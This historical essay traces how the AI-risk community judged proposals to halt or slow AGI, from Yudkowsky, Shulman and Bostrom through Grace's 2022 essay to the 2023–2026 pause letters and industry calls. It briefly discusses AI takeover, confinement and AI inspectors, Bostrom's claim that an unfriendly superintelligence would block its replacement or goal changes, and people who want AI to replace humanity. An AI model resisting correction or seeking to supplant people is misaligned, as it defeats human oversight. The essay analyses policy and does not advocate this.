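However, a project that breaks the ban may not succeed. Suppose a project working on AGI has a 1% chance of finishing in any year. The table compares the chance that every project stops with the chance that the world still has no AGI after ten years.

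| Restriction | Chance that every project stops | Chance of no AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.004% |
| Each project has a 99% chance of obeying | 37% | 91% |
| Each project has a 90% chance of obeying | 0.003% | 38% |
| Each project has a 90% chance of obeying, and inspectors immediately stop half of those that disobey | 0.6% | 62% |

A ban can therefore delay AGI considerably even if somebody is almost certain to break it. The example overstates the delay in some ways. The strongest projects might be the most likely to refuse, and one refusal could provoke others. The chance of success would also rise over time as computers and published research improved. But the example also understates the delay by assuming that people can work as fast in secret as in the open.

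Yudkowsky argued against mere delay by comparing it to dealing cards from a deck, since anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. This shows that a temporary halt is not enough, but people could use the extra time to learn how to build a safe machine.

His classification allowed for slowing AI as a majoritarian strategy. But he thought that a political movement needed decades of work and a lot of luck, and that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than changing politics worldwide. He preferred a local strategy. If the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building another, it would be enough for one group to build a friendly one.

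That group would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone less careful finished. In the example above, one careful project among 100 equally fast ones would have a 1% chance of finishing first. If a ban stopped all but ten of its rivals, that chance would rise to about 9%. So Yudkowsky's strategy also depended on what everyone else did, and a partial restriction would have helped it, as long as the careful project was exempt.

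### Shulman on arms control

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, looked more closely at whether governments could cooperate. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he noted that several writers had asked for regulation to slow the field and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Narrow AI or early AGIs could help them enforce an agreement by searching surveillance data for signs of secret projects.

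Shulman also suggested using intelligent machines as inspectors. A government might give such an inspector unlimited access to its laboratories, because the inspector could report treaty violations and nothing else. This would ease the conflict between verification and secrecy that Joy had noticed, but both sides would have to trust the machine. The inspector would not be available while nobody knows how to build a trustworthy AGI, which is when inspection would be most needed.

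Using narrow AI for surveillance avoids this circular problem but requires watching many people. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the public would accept mass surveillance solely because of AGI risk. But they noted that advanced research usually needs large investments, which governments might detect by less intrusive means.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) continued this work on arms races and intelligence explosions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman followed with a mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice*, which they summarised in a forum post, *AI arms race*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by neglecting safety. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. Knowing how capable their rivals are can also increase the danger, because it leads teams to take greater risks.

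This model supports partial restriction. A licensing scheme that halved the number of teams could reduce the danger even if the remaining teams carried on. But inspections might increase the danger if they showed each team how far its rivals had got, which is another reason for inspectors to report only violations.

The same researchers also studied mistakes among people who mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. If each relies on their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for all of them, so the group acts too often. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that when the agents are identical, none can gain by being the only one to depart from the strategy that is best for all of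 them. Such agents could agree to be more cautious without anyone enforcing the agreement. Real AGI projects had different goals and expected different rewards, so an agreement among them would still need enforcement.

The risk community therefore had people who understood arms control and took it seriously, but their papers did not lead to a draft treaty or a campaign.

### The survey's verdict on relinquishment

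The fullest statement of the community's position is the survey of responses to AGI risk. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser invited comments on a draft in November 2012 and promised to judge the proposals "from an SI-ish point of view", meaning the Singularity Institute's. They had never met anyone who knew all the proposals, and they had not known all of them either. Many people in the community may therefore have rejected relinquishment without reading much of the case for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy published the survey as a technical report in July 2013 and in a journal in December 2014.

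The survey names five kinds of proposal as promising for the medium term:

- regulation
- merging people with machines, preferably by copying human minds into computers
- confinement
- an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions
- "motivational weaknesses", such as goals so easy to satisfy that the machine would gain little by fighting people

For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred a machine that learns human values, and their alternative was a machine built like a human mind. They agreed with writers who saw funding safe AGI research as the main solution.

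They supported regulation cautiously. They did not expect any soon, because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, and they warned that one uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They still supported it because countries had successfully regulated many technologies together, and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

They dismissed relinquishment because it had many of the same problems as regulation, but worse, and because there was no historical precedent for it and no theoretical reason to expect it to work.

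Sotala and Yampolskiy did not demand a precedent from the technical proposals, although nobody had ever given a machine human values. They wrote that it might be impossible to formally prove a self-modifying AGI's changes safe, but that people should at least try, since nothing else could give high confidence in the machine. They could have said the same of a worldwide halt. One possible defence of this difference in treatment is that failed research does little harm, whereas a failed ban might give careless projects the lead. That is a good reason not to impose a ban that only a few countries will obey, but it does not justify giving up the search for one that would work.

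Their verdict on relinquishment is also narrower than it sounds. They counted review boards and Grant Wilson's treaty as regulation, so the regulation they endorsed included temporary prohibitions and outright bans on individual projects.

Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the technical proposals also needed wide cooperation, since making some AGIs safe would not be enough if others could still do great harm. Confinement, for example, would solve the problem only if every successful project used it, at least until someone built a safe AGI. The best argument for preferring technical measures to a ban is that more companies would probably accept them, because a company can add a safety feature and still sell its product but has to close the project to obey a ban.

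Later research gives some support to both sides. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social attitudes strongly affect whether anyone develops a technology. If Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers to test its covid vaccine, against medical norms and the regulator's standards, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. This shows that firms hold back from valuable work when their profession condemns it. But this is one specific practice, so it does not refute the claim that nobody has given up a general technology.

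Society might also be able to give up AGI and keep most of the benefits of AI. MIRI now favours a halt, but *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website for its leaders' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes exceptions for medical AI that has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality".

### The hope of building a friendly superintelligence

The hope for a good outcome is the best documented of the other motives. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that he thought would produce a benevolent AI. The Singularity Institute planned to build a safe AI itself. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology to eliminate disease.

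In the same chapter, Yudkowsky considers a slower route, in which people first make themselves more intelligent. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans arrived in time to build a friendly AI. But if AI was easier to achieve than enhancement, he argued, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal, because someone else would build an unfriendly AI first. Anyone who preferred enhancement would have to speed it up, he wrote, since "it would be difficult to convince me to slow down".

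Even some of the institute's critics thought in terms of building some kind of AI first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested an AI that would work like a calculator and have no goals of its own. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought the first team to build one might become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI.

At least one person close to the community proposed delay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who regularly took part in its online discussions, argued in 2004 that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to increase human intelligence. In 2011 Dai suggested producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and perhaps "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts" until they had grown up. This would have required a delay of at least two decades, since a child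 born in 2012 would not have been an adult researcher until the 2030s.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai goes further and argues that MIRI's plan predictably inspired others to join the race and made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money. Shane Legg, for example, first heard of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

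Commenters on the post disputed this history. One pointed out that giving talks and introducing people is different from planning to build an AI, and that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger in 2000. This commenter had understood MIRI to be saying that its plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as working on the technical problem, building a research field, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Others replied with documents from 2001 and with memories of discussions at MIRI about using an AI to stop everyone else.

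The documents show that the institute once meant to build a superintelligence, but not that this crowded out a campaign for a pause. To show that, one would need to find people who tried to start such a campaign and lost support to MIRI, and Dai does not name any. Dai also admitted having no direct evidence that Yudkowsky's optimism drew people away from enhancing human intelligence.

Yudkowsky's personal influence may explain part of the pattern. *The problem of graceful deference*, another forum post, argues that Yudkowsky's role as a founder led others to put too much effort into technical research. Its author, who worked on decision theory in about 2016, wishes they had admitted to choosing it mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, and because "it seems interesting and I know math". This is one person's recollection from just after the period, but it suggests how an untested judgment,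 such as that a halt was impossible, could spread through a small group.

### Goodwill, public alarm and long timelines

The risk community also had reasons to stay on good terms with AI researchers. It hoped to recruit some of them, and it shared funders and friends with people building AGI. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, both gave money to the institute and invested in DeepMind. A public demand to close DeepMind would have put the institute in conflict with two of its main donors.

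There is little direct evidence that the wish for AI developers' goodwill changed anyone's position before 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy did write that regulation might fail unless AI developers supported it, but they were arguing about how to make regulation work. The clearest statements are from later years. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), for example, Katja Grace was still answering the objection that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. The wish for goodwill probably mattered, but its importance is hard to measure.

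The evidence is weaker that fear of alarming the public kept the risk community from supporting restriction. Muehlhauser and Vassar praised Barrat's frightening book, and leaders who mainly feared public alarm would be unlikely to do that. They may have worried more specifically about the kind of alarm associated with opponents of technology, who had a reputation for radicalism.

The evidence is mixed on whether the risk community passed over restriction because it believed AGI was decades away. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that their institute did not forecast when advanced AI would arrive, and that it was looking for "points of leverage" to improve the outcome. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought nobody should be confident that AGI was near or that it was far off. Some forum users were more relaxed. When one asked whether anyone was working on an international protocol of the kind Shulman had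 discussed, another replied that AI was advancing at a manageable pace, so there was little demand for slowing it down.

Long timelines are also a poor argument against a political campaign. Yudkowsky thought a majoritarian strategy could work only for people who had decades to pursue it, so if AGI was forty years away, that was a reason to start a movement early. The belief that AGI was distant better explains why governments and most AI researchers ignored the subject than why people who already feared AGI rejected restriction.

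### The dissenters' own weaknesses

The people who wanted restrictions gave the risk community little to join. McKibben knew how to build a movement, but the one he helped found in 2008, 350.org, campaigns on climate change. Someone who wanted to give money or time to a campaign against AGI would not have found one.

Their plans for enforcement also lacked detail, apart from Wilson's proposed treaty, which appeared only in 2013. Some of these writers, including Barrat and eventually Berglas, thought a ban could not work.

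A better organised group would probably still have failed to get a law. The ETC Group had staff and experience, but governments did not impose the moratorium on nanotechnology it asked for. AI's opponents also faced a profession that told the public there was nothing to fear. But a small group with a workable treaty proposal might have persuaded part of the risk community, which had rejected a halt after very little study. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for example, gave relinquishment about one page out of 33.

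The most likely reason the dissenters had little influence is that most people in the community sincerely believed a halt was impossible, largely for the reasons Vinge had given in 1993. They wrote this repeatedly at the time, including in technical papers, where they had no need to flatter anyone. The hope of building a friendly AI probably made the belief easier to hold, because people who already had a plan they liked had less reason to check whether a halt was really hopeless. The other motives probably mattered less until the community began to win over leading AI researchers.

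### *Superintelligence* and the open letter of January 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to a much larger audience of scientists. He argued that controlling a superintelligence looked quite difficult, and that people would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its goals. He did not claim that a breakthrough was near.

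In 2002 Bostrom had wanted superintelligence early, but in the book he argued that slower progress in computer hardware is probably better for humanity's long-run survival, because it leaves more time to solve the control problem. He did not ask governments to slow hardware progress, as Berglas and Branwen had. He still favoured differential technological development, and he wanted more talented people to work on control and strategy.

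He explained his pessimism about a halt by comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he thought there was almost no chance that all of them would be sensible. Like Yudkowsky, he considered a halt only as a unanimous strategy, which leaves out the possibility of taking away most of the triggers without persuading every child.

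Much of the debate that followed was about whether the danger was real, and anyone who wanted a ban would first have had to convince people that it was. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed the book and a discussion of it on the website Edge.org. It considered the discussion broadly representative of the arguments it had seen against treating AI risk as important.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought AI researchers and members of the risk community together in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. The institute then published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", but not for a licence, a limit or a pause. The letter stressed the benefits of AI, including the possible end of disease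 and poverty, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind signed the letter. Within days Musk promised $10 million for the research. Safety research was becoming respectable among AI scientists, which Barrat and Joy had not achieved. The letter could attract people who were building AGI because signing it did not require them to give anything up or change what their companies were doing.

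That July the institute published another letter, and this one asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had already signed it, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They were willing to prohibit one dangerous use of AI, much as Kurzweil had recommended in 2000, while research toward AGI continued.

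## The return of calls to halt AI and the reassessment of the early dissenters, 2022 to 2026

On 22 December 2022, nearly eight years after the Puerto Rico meeting, AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by its lead researcher, Katja Grace. She asked why people who thought AI might kill everyone were not trying to slow it down. In her account, some people had proposed to design a godlike, perfectly good AI before anyone built a bad one, but gave up after a decade and a half of work. When others then suggested stopping the dangerous AI, they dismissed the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a great many people.

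"This seems like an error to me," Grace wrote. She favoured slowing AI only tentatively, but she was more confident that people should not hold political plans to a stricter standard than technical ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy had done so in their survey, asking for a precedent for relinquishment but not for giving a machine human values.

She also listed motives that people seldom defended in public. Some hoped that a good AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. Others found the science fascinating, disliked conflict or hated to side with the Luddites. Grace also suspected that people tended to see a rule as worthless if it failed to stop every dangerous project. That fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had both treated a halt as workable only if everyone obeyed. She warned that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

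### Technologies that people held back

Grace listed exceptions to the claim that valuable technologies are unstoppable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Fear and regulation slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Even without opposition, people can be slow to take up a valuable discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

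Her best example is human genetic engineering. A country that improved its children's health or intelligence might gain an advantage over others, yet hardly any has tried, and this restraint came about largely without a treaty. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. This is a better precedent than Japan's guns or China's ships, because many rival states held back at the same time.

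The strep A case shows that restraint is possible, but that restraint may have been unwise, since an early vaccine might have saved millions of lives. A single forbidden AGI might also endanger the rest of humanity, which a few edited babies do not. The list refutes Vinge's claim that no law or custom can hold back a profitable technology, but it doesn't show that customs would be strong enough to prevent AGI.

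### Whether rivals have to race

Grace also questioned the assumption that rival countries are in an arms race. In one of her examples, each of two players can build an AI at a cost of 1. If either builds one, both players may lose everything, which is worth 10 to each. If they survive and only one has built an AI, that player takes 10 from the other.

Grace worked out the case of a 50% risk of destruction, but the same payoffs can be used for other levels of risk. Below 45%, a player does better to build regardless of what the other does, and above 90%, a player does better not to build, even if the other does. Between those thresholds, each player does better to match the other's choice, so two players who trust each other can both stop. The exact thresholds mean little, because Grace invented the payoffs.

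A second example is more surprising because the risk is low. An unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of destroying humanity and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player faces a rival who is racing and ignoring safety. If the player puts everything into safety research, the rival will certainly finish first but will benefit from half of that research. Grace found that the player should still put everything into safety.

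A rough calculation supports Grace's view. If extinction counts as 0 and the best future as 100, racing has an expected value of about 86 and safety research about 90. But she assumed that the rival would use a safe AGI almost as well as the player would. If every outcome were worth half as much under the rival's control, the values would be about 65 for racing and 45 for safety research. Much of the disagreement about China therefore depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with extinction, and people who agree about the risk from AI may still disagree about that.

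### Objections to Grace's essay

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, thought that many of Grace's arguments were for AI policy in general rather than for slowing AI in particular. He would have used "slowing AI" only for measures that reduce how fast AI capabilities improve. His complaint is partly fair, because her list of options included better publication rules and new safety precautions, which many people already supported. A reader could accept most of the list and still oppose a halt.

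Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quoted, defended the community's old choice. He expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried too, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world without interference. She added that people outside the risk community could campaign if its own members feared losing friends. This last answer is the most useful because it separates whether a campaign is a good idea from who should run it.

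Others argued that slowing down early could be wasteful, because a pause would be worth more later if safety research works best on systems that are nearly dangerous. Grace thought this could go either way. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, another researcher in the community, had estimated that speeding up AI could easily reduce the total risk of catastrophe, since AI might help with other dangers. Grace had not heard this argument recently and suspected that opinions had changed.

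Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most pessimistic objection in 2022. He wrote that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He argued that if the leading companies held back, weaker ones would catch up within a few years. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. He didn't expect that to happen, but within months he was calling for something close to it.

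### From a six-month pause to a delay until 2040

Slowing AI then became a common aim in the risk community. Several members credited Grace's essay, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT only three weeks before she published it, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the essay.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the end of the month (Kahn, 2023). The number later passed 30,000, but no company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to make companies pause, because executives were caught in a "race to the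 bottom".

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Reason (2023) criticised both demands. It objected that developers would need nearly perfect foresight to be confident, as the letter required, that a system's effects would be positive. Michael Dertouzos had made much the same objection to Joy in 2000. A weakness of both objections is that regulators approve drugs without foreseeing every effect.

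Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a halt through protests and lobbying. This gave people who wanted to work for a halt a campaign to join, which they had not had in 2013. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it had pursued for two decades. It thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the public had become more willing to listen. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argued for a worldwide halt.

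A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more gradual plan in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country can check that the other is complying, and companies publish "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Kokotajlo put it to Axios' *First look*. The restraint is mild. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Kokotajlo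 told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". The plan would do little to reassure McKibben, who feared that machines would make human effort pointless.

By then people inside the industry were asking for a slower pace. Workers at leading AI companies did so in July, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Isaac's (2026) New York Times article, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed.

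| Date | Who asked | What they wanted | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky | No large training runs anywhere | No date |
| October 2025 | Signatories of the superintelligence statement | No development of superintelligence | Once scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
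| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and on AI research | After decades |
| July 2026 | AI Futures Project | A verified slowdown by the United States and China | With superintelligence in 2040 |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower improvement in capabilities | No date |

These demands differ as much as the early ones did. The superintelligence statement would forbid one kind of machine and allow other AI, so it resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Scher and colleagues are closer to Joy, who wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the restriction narrow enough that it has little effect on other sciences.

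Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this guess. At least four such leaders had publicly agreed, but in November the investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, was still pleading with developers not to build AI that rapidly improves itself. Leaders may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to get than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

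Governments had not supplied one either. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that September, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how intelligent their systems may become and to put safeguards in place before each further step, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. De Garis had imagined the United Nations setting such a limit after a series of accidents, though he expected it to end in war.

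Some people remained sceptical of a pause. When Anthropic raised the idea in June, the Internet Governance Project replied in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that humans were still around three years after the first letter. That is weak evidence against the risk, because most people who feared extinction expected it from machines far more capable than those of 2023.

### How Yudkowsky came to support a ban

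Yudkowsky (2000) had once ridiculed the people who proposed restriction. In a June 2000 mailing list post, he wrote that Joy and de Garis made portentous statements and seemed to enjoy "acting concerned" in front of television cameras. "Relinquishment? Cosmists versus Terrans?" he asked. "What planet did these guys grow up on?" He thought their remedies were utterly unrealistic and saw no sign that either man was really trying to prevent the disasters they predicted.

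Joy never founded an organisation and de Garis went on building artificial brains, so the criticism of their effort had some merit. But in 2023 Yudkowsky asked for a stricter and more definite ban than Joy ever had. In 2000 he had no reason to want a ban, because he did not yet believe that AI was dangerous. Once he did, he preferred making superintelligence safe to banning it, but he later came to think that nobody would learn how in time.

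Yudkowsky also relaxed his standard for a successful ban. In 2007 he had required everyone to obey it, but in *Why a research ban?*, an answer on the website for his book with Soares, the two expect some people to disobey. They guess that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Research would continue in secret, but much more slowly. Yudkowsky could have made this case much earlier.

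He might reply that enforcement had become easier because the most capable systems now needed huge numbers of specialised chips. That is a good defence of his change of mind, but it was not a reason to stop studying the question in the meantime.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the community, moved in a similar direction. In 2022 he collected arguments against slowing AI, such as the risk of losing a race to less careful countries, and Grace wrote partly to answer him. In July 2026 he presented the AI Futures Project's plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calling it "a wish list, a positive vision". The plan would slow China too, so he could present it without abandoning his earlier objection.

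Some people who came to support slowing AI still had misgivings. Voters often care most about lost jobs, copyright or false news, and such objections would also apply to many technologies that don't endanger lives. A movement that wins by raising these objections might restrict far more than dangerous AI.

### Whether the new campaigns remember the old dissenters

The new campaigners seldom seem to cite the early ones. Grace discusses nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the biologists' moratorium without mentioning Joy or McKibben, who had used such examples before her. She also suggests regulating chip production without mentioning Berglas, and Asilomar-style precautions without mentioning Barrat. Yudkowsky and Soares name none of these writers in their answer about banning research.

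Web searches pairing Joy's or de Garis's name with the debate about a pause found no campaign that cited either man. There may be exceptions, since the searches did not cover Berglas or Barrat and the campaigns' own websites were not checked.

People may leave out Joy for tactical reasons, since he spent much of his essay on nanotechnology and quoted a terrorist, but forgetting is at least as likely an explanation. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated many points that people had made there and on LessWrong several years earlier, as its author discovered during a final review. If writers overlook posts on their own forum, they can easily miss an essay that Berglas put online in 2008.

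The ideas could also have come back without anyone remembering their source. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the arms-control agreement at the centre of Plan A as "an old and simple idea". Anyone who fears AGI will think of not building it, and if they look for a way to enforce that, they will soon notice that AGI needs chips. The early dissenters deserve credit for speaking first, but there is little sign that they caused the later calls to halt AI.

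### Pethokoukis on the harm Joy did

Joy's essay still has readers, some of them critical. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy and wants faster growth and more risk-taking, suggests that the essay's publication in April 2000 marked America's turn from optimism about technology to fear of it. He denies that Joy was prescient, arguing that self-copying nanomachines remain a cliché of science fiction, that gene editing looks more promising than frightening, and that AI has only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future needs people, "at least as workers".

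He is right about nanotechnology but judges AI too quickly. Joy expected an intelligent robot around 2030, so a debate that became serious in the early 2020s was, if anything, early.

Pethokoukis also suggests that fears like Joy's may have steered the US National Nanotechnology Initiative away from its most ambitious goal. The programme began in 2000 amid talk of tiny machines that could build almost anything, but it mostly produced better coatings, fabrics and lubricants. If he is right, the absence of such machines does not show that Joy's warning was wrong, because people may have heeded it, and relinquishment would have worked in at least one country. But chemists such as the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley were arguing at the time that the machines could not work, and that alone might explain why the government did not fund them.

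To show what such fears may cost, Pethokoukis quotes the economist Eli Dourado's estimate that getting nanotechnology a year earlier would be worth about a trillion dollars, even if it had only a 1% chance of doubling the world's output. The estimate doesn't account for the danger. If a human life is worth a million dollars, which is far less than American regulators assume, eight billion lives are worth 8,000 trillion. The expected harm of hurrying would then outweigh that benefit if it raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Joy and Pethokoukis disagree about whether the risk is larger than that, and the size of the economic benefit can't settle their disagreement.

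### Landau-Taylor on publicity

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, criticises the risk community for a different reason. He argues that by telling the world superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, the community inspired people to build it. He points to DeepMind, which the community's donors had helped to fund, and to OpenAI. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the 2015 letter on safety and helped to found OpenAI within the year. Landau-Taylor writes that leading members of the community have since said they regret helping to launch such companies.

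He also says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the community, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both agreed this was entirely plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh this risk. He was recalling this twelve years later, but his account is consistent with Wei Dai's complaint that MIRI's own plan drew others into the race.

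Landau-Taylor's history does not vindicate the early dissenters, though. Joy, de Garis and Barrat also told large audiences that machines would soon become immensely powerful, and an ambitious investor could have drawn the same conclusion from their books as from Yudkowsky's essays. A campaign for a ban would at least have told people not to build such machines, but to frighten anyone it would also have had to describe how powerful they would be.

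He does not want a pause now either. He sees no reason to think that society will handle AGI better in ten years, since he believes that American institutions are getting worse, and he expects a government convinced of AI's importance to develop it for the military. The second argument is stronger. Governments did respond to the atomic bomb by building more bombs, and warning the wrong officials could do harm. The first is weaker because researchers can use the extra time to learn how to control AI, even while politics deteriorates.

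On LessWrong, some readers of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected that Landau-Taylor treated the whole community as a single movement. One reader who also expected AGI to take a long time said that none of his reasoning about forecasts resembled their own.

### De Garis's Cosmists in 2026

Few politicians discuss whether machines deserve to replace people, although de Garis expected that dispute to dominate global politics later this century.

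Some technologists want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. De Garis's Cosmists held nearly the same view and also talked of a cosmic perspective.

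So he was right that such people would exist and that some would work on AI, but they still seem to be rare. The organiser of the New York meeting told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

### Right all along, or right only later

The early dissenters look better in 2026 than they did in 2013, partly because a ban has become easier to define and enforce. In 2008 a law against AGI would have needed a definition that nobody could supply. In 2023 the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" could use GPT-4 as its limit and call for a pause in training anything more powerful. Training such a system also required large numbers of chips that inspectors could find.

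Public opinion had changed too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes from a model that a moratorium serves a country's own interests when losing control of AI would be harmful enough compared with the other stakes. As signs that countries are moving in that direction, it cites 2023 polls in which about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause and 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about the dangers of advanced AI.

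All this supports the view that restriction became practical only recently. But the paper's evidence is about what people believe, and beliefs can change before the technology does. Grace reported that strangers, including a make-up artist and a taxi driver in Santiago, had readily agreed with her that AI might be dangerous. She thought intellectuals who already knew the risk community were the hardest to convince. But agreeing in conversation is much easier than joining a campaign, and Barrat's readers did not start one. It probably took ChatGPT to turn a vague worry into a political demand.

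Events have not fully vindicated the dissenters either. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether it would kill people. Joy never said which AI research should stop. Berglas was probably right that a freeze on chips would hold back AI. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 would have needed about 30 years of continuous work to complete a training run smaller than the largest ones companies do now. But his freeze would have made everyone give up better computers to avert a danger that very few people believed in, and no government would have agreed to it.

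The risk community's mistake was to conclude that a halt was impossible and then do little to find out what would make one possible. That is a narrower mistake than failing to demand a ban in 2005. A few researchers could have drafted a treaty, studied how to inspect computer centres and looked for allies in arms control, and most of that work would have been useful even if AGI had taken a century. Yudkowsky had thought that a political movement needed decades. If a movement takes 20 years to build, one started in 2003 would have been ready when the pause letter appeared in 2023. One started with the letter would not be ready until 2043, well after the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence without a slowdown.

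The movement has grown much faster than Yudkowsky estimated. Three and a half years after the first letter, the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that they wanted a slower pace, so the community lost less by waiting than his estimate implies. But it still lost time for planning a halt. Shulman had written about arms control for AI in 2009, but MIRI's researchers did not publish their draft treaty until November 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for a global halt, still lists as open questions which AI systems people could safely use during a halt and how it could survive a change of government. When Amodei and his rivals said in September 2026 that they wanted a slower pace, the most detailed plans for enforcing one were less than a year old.

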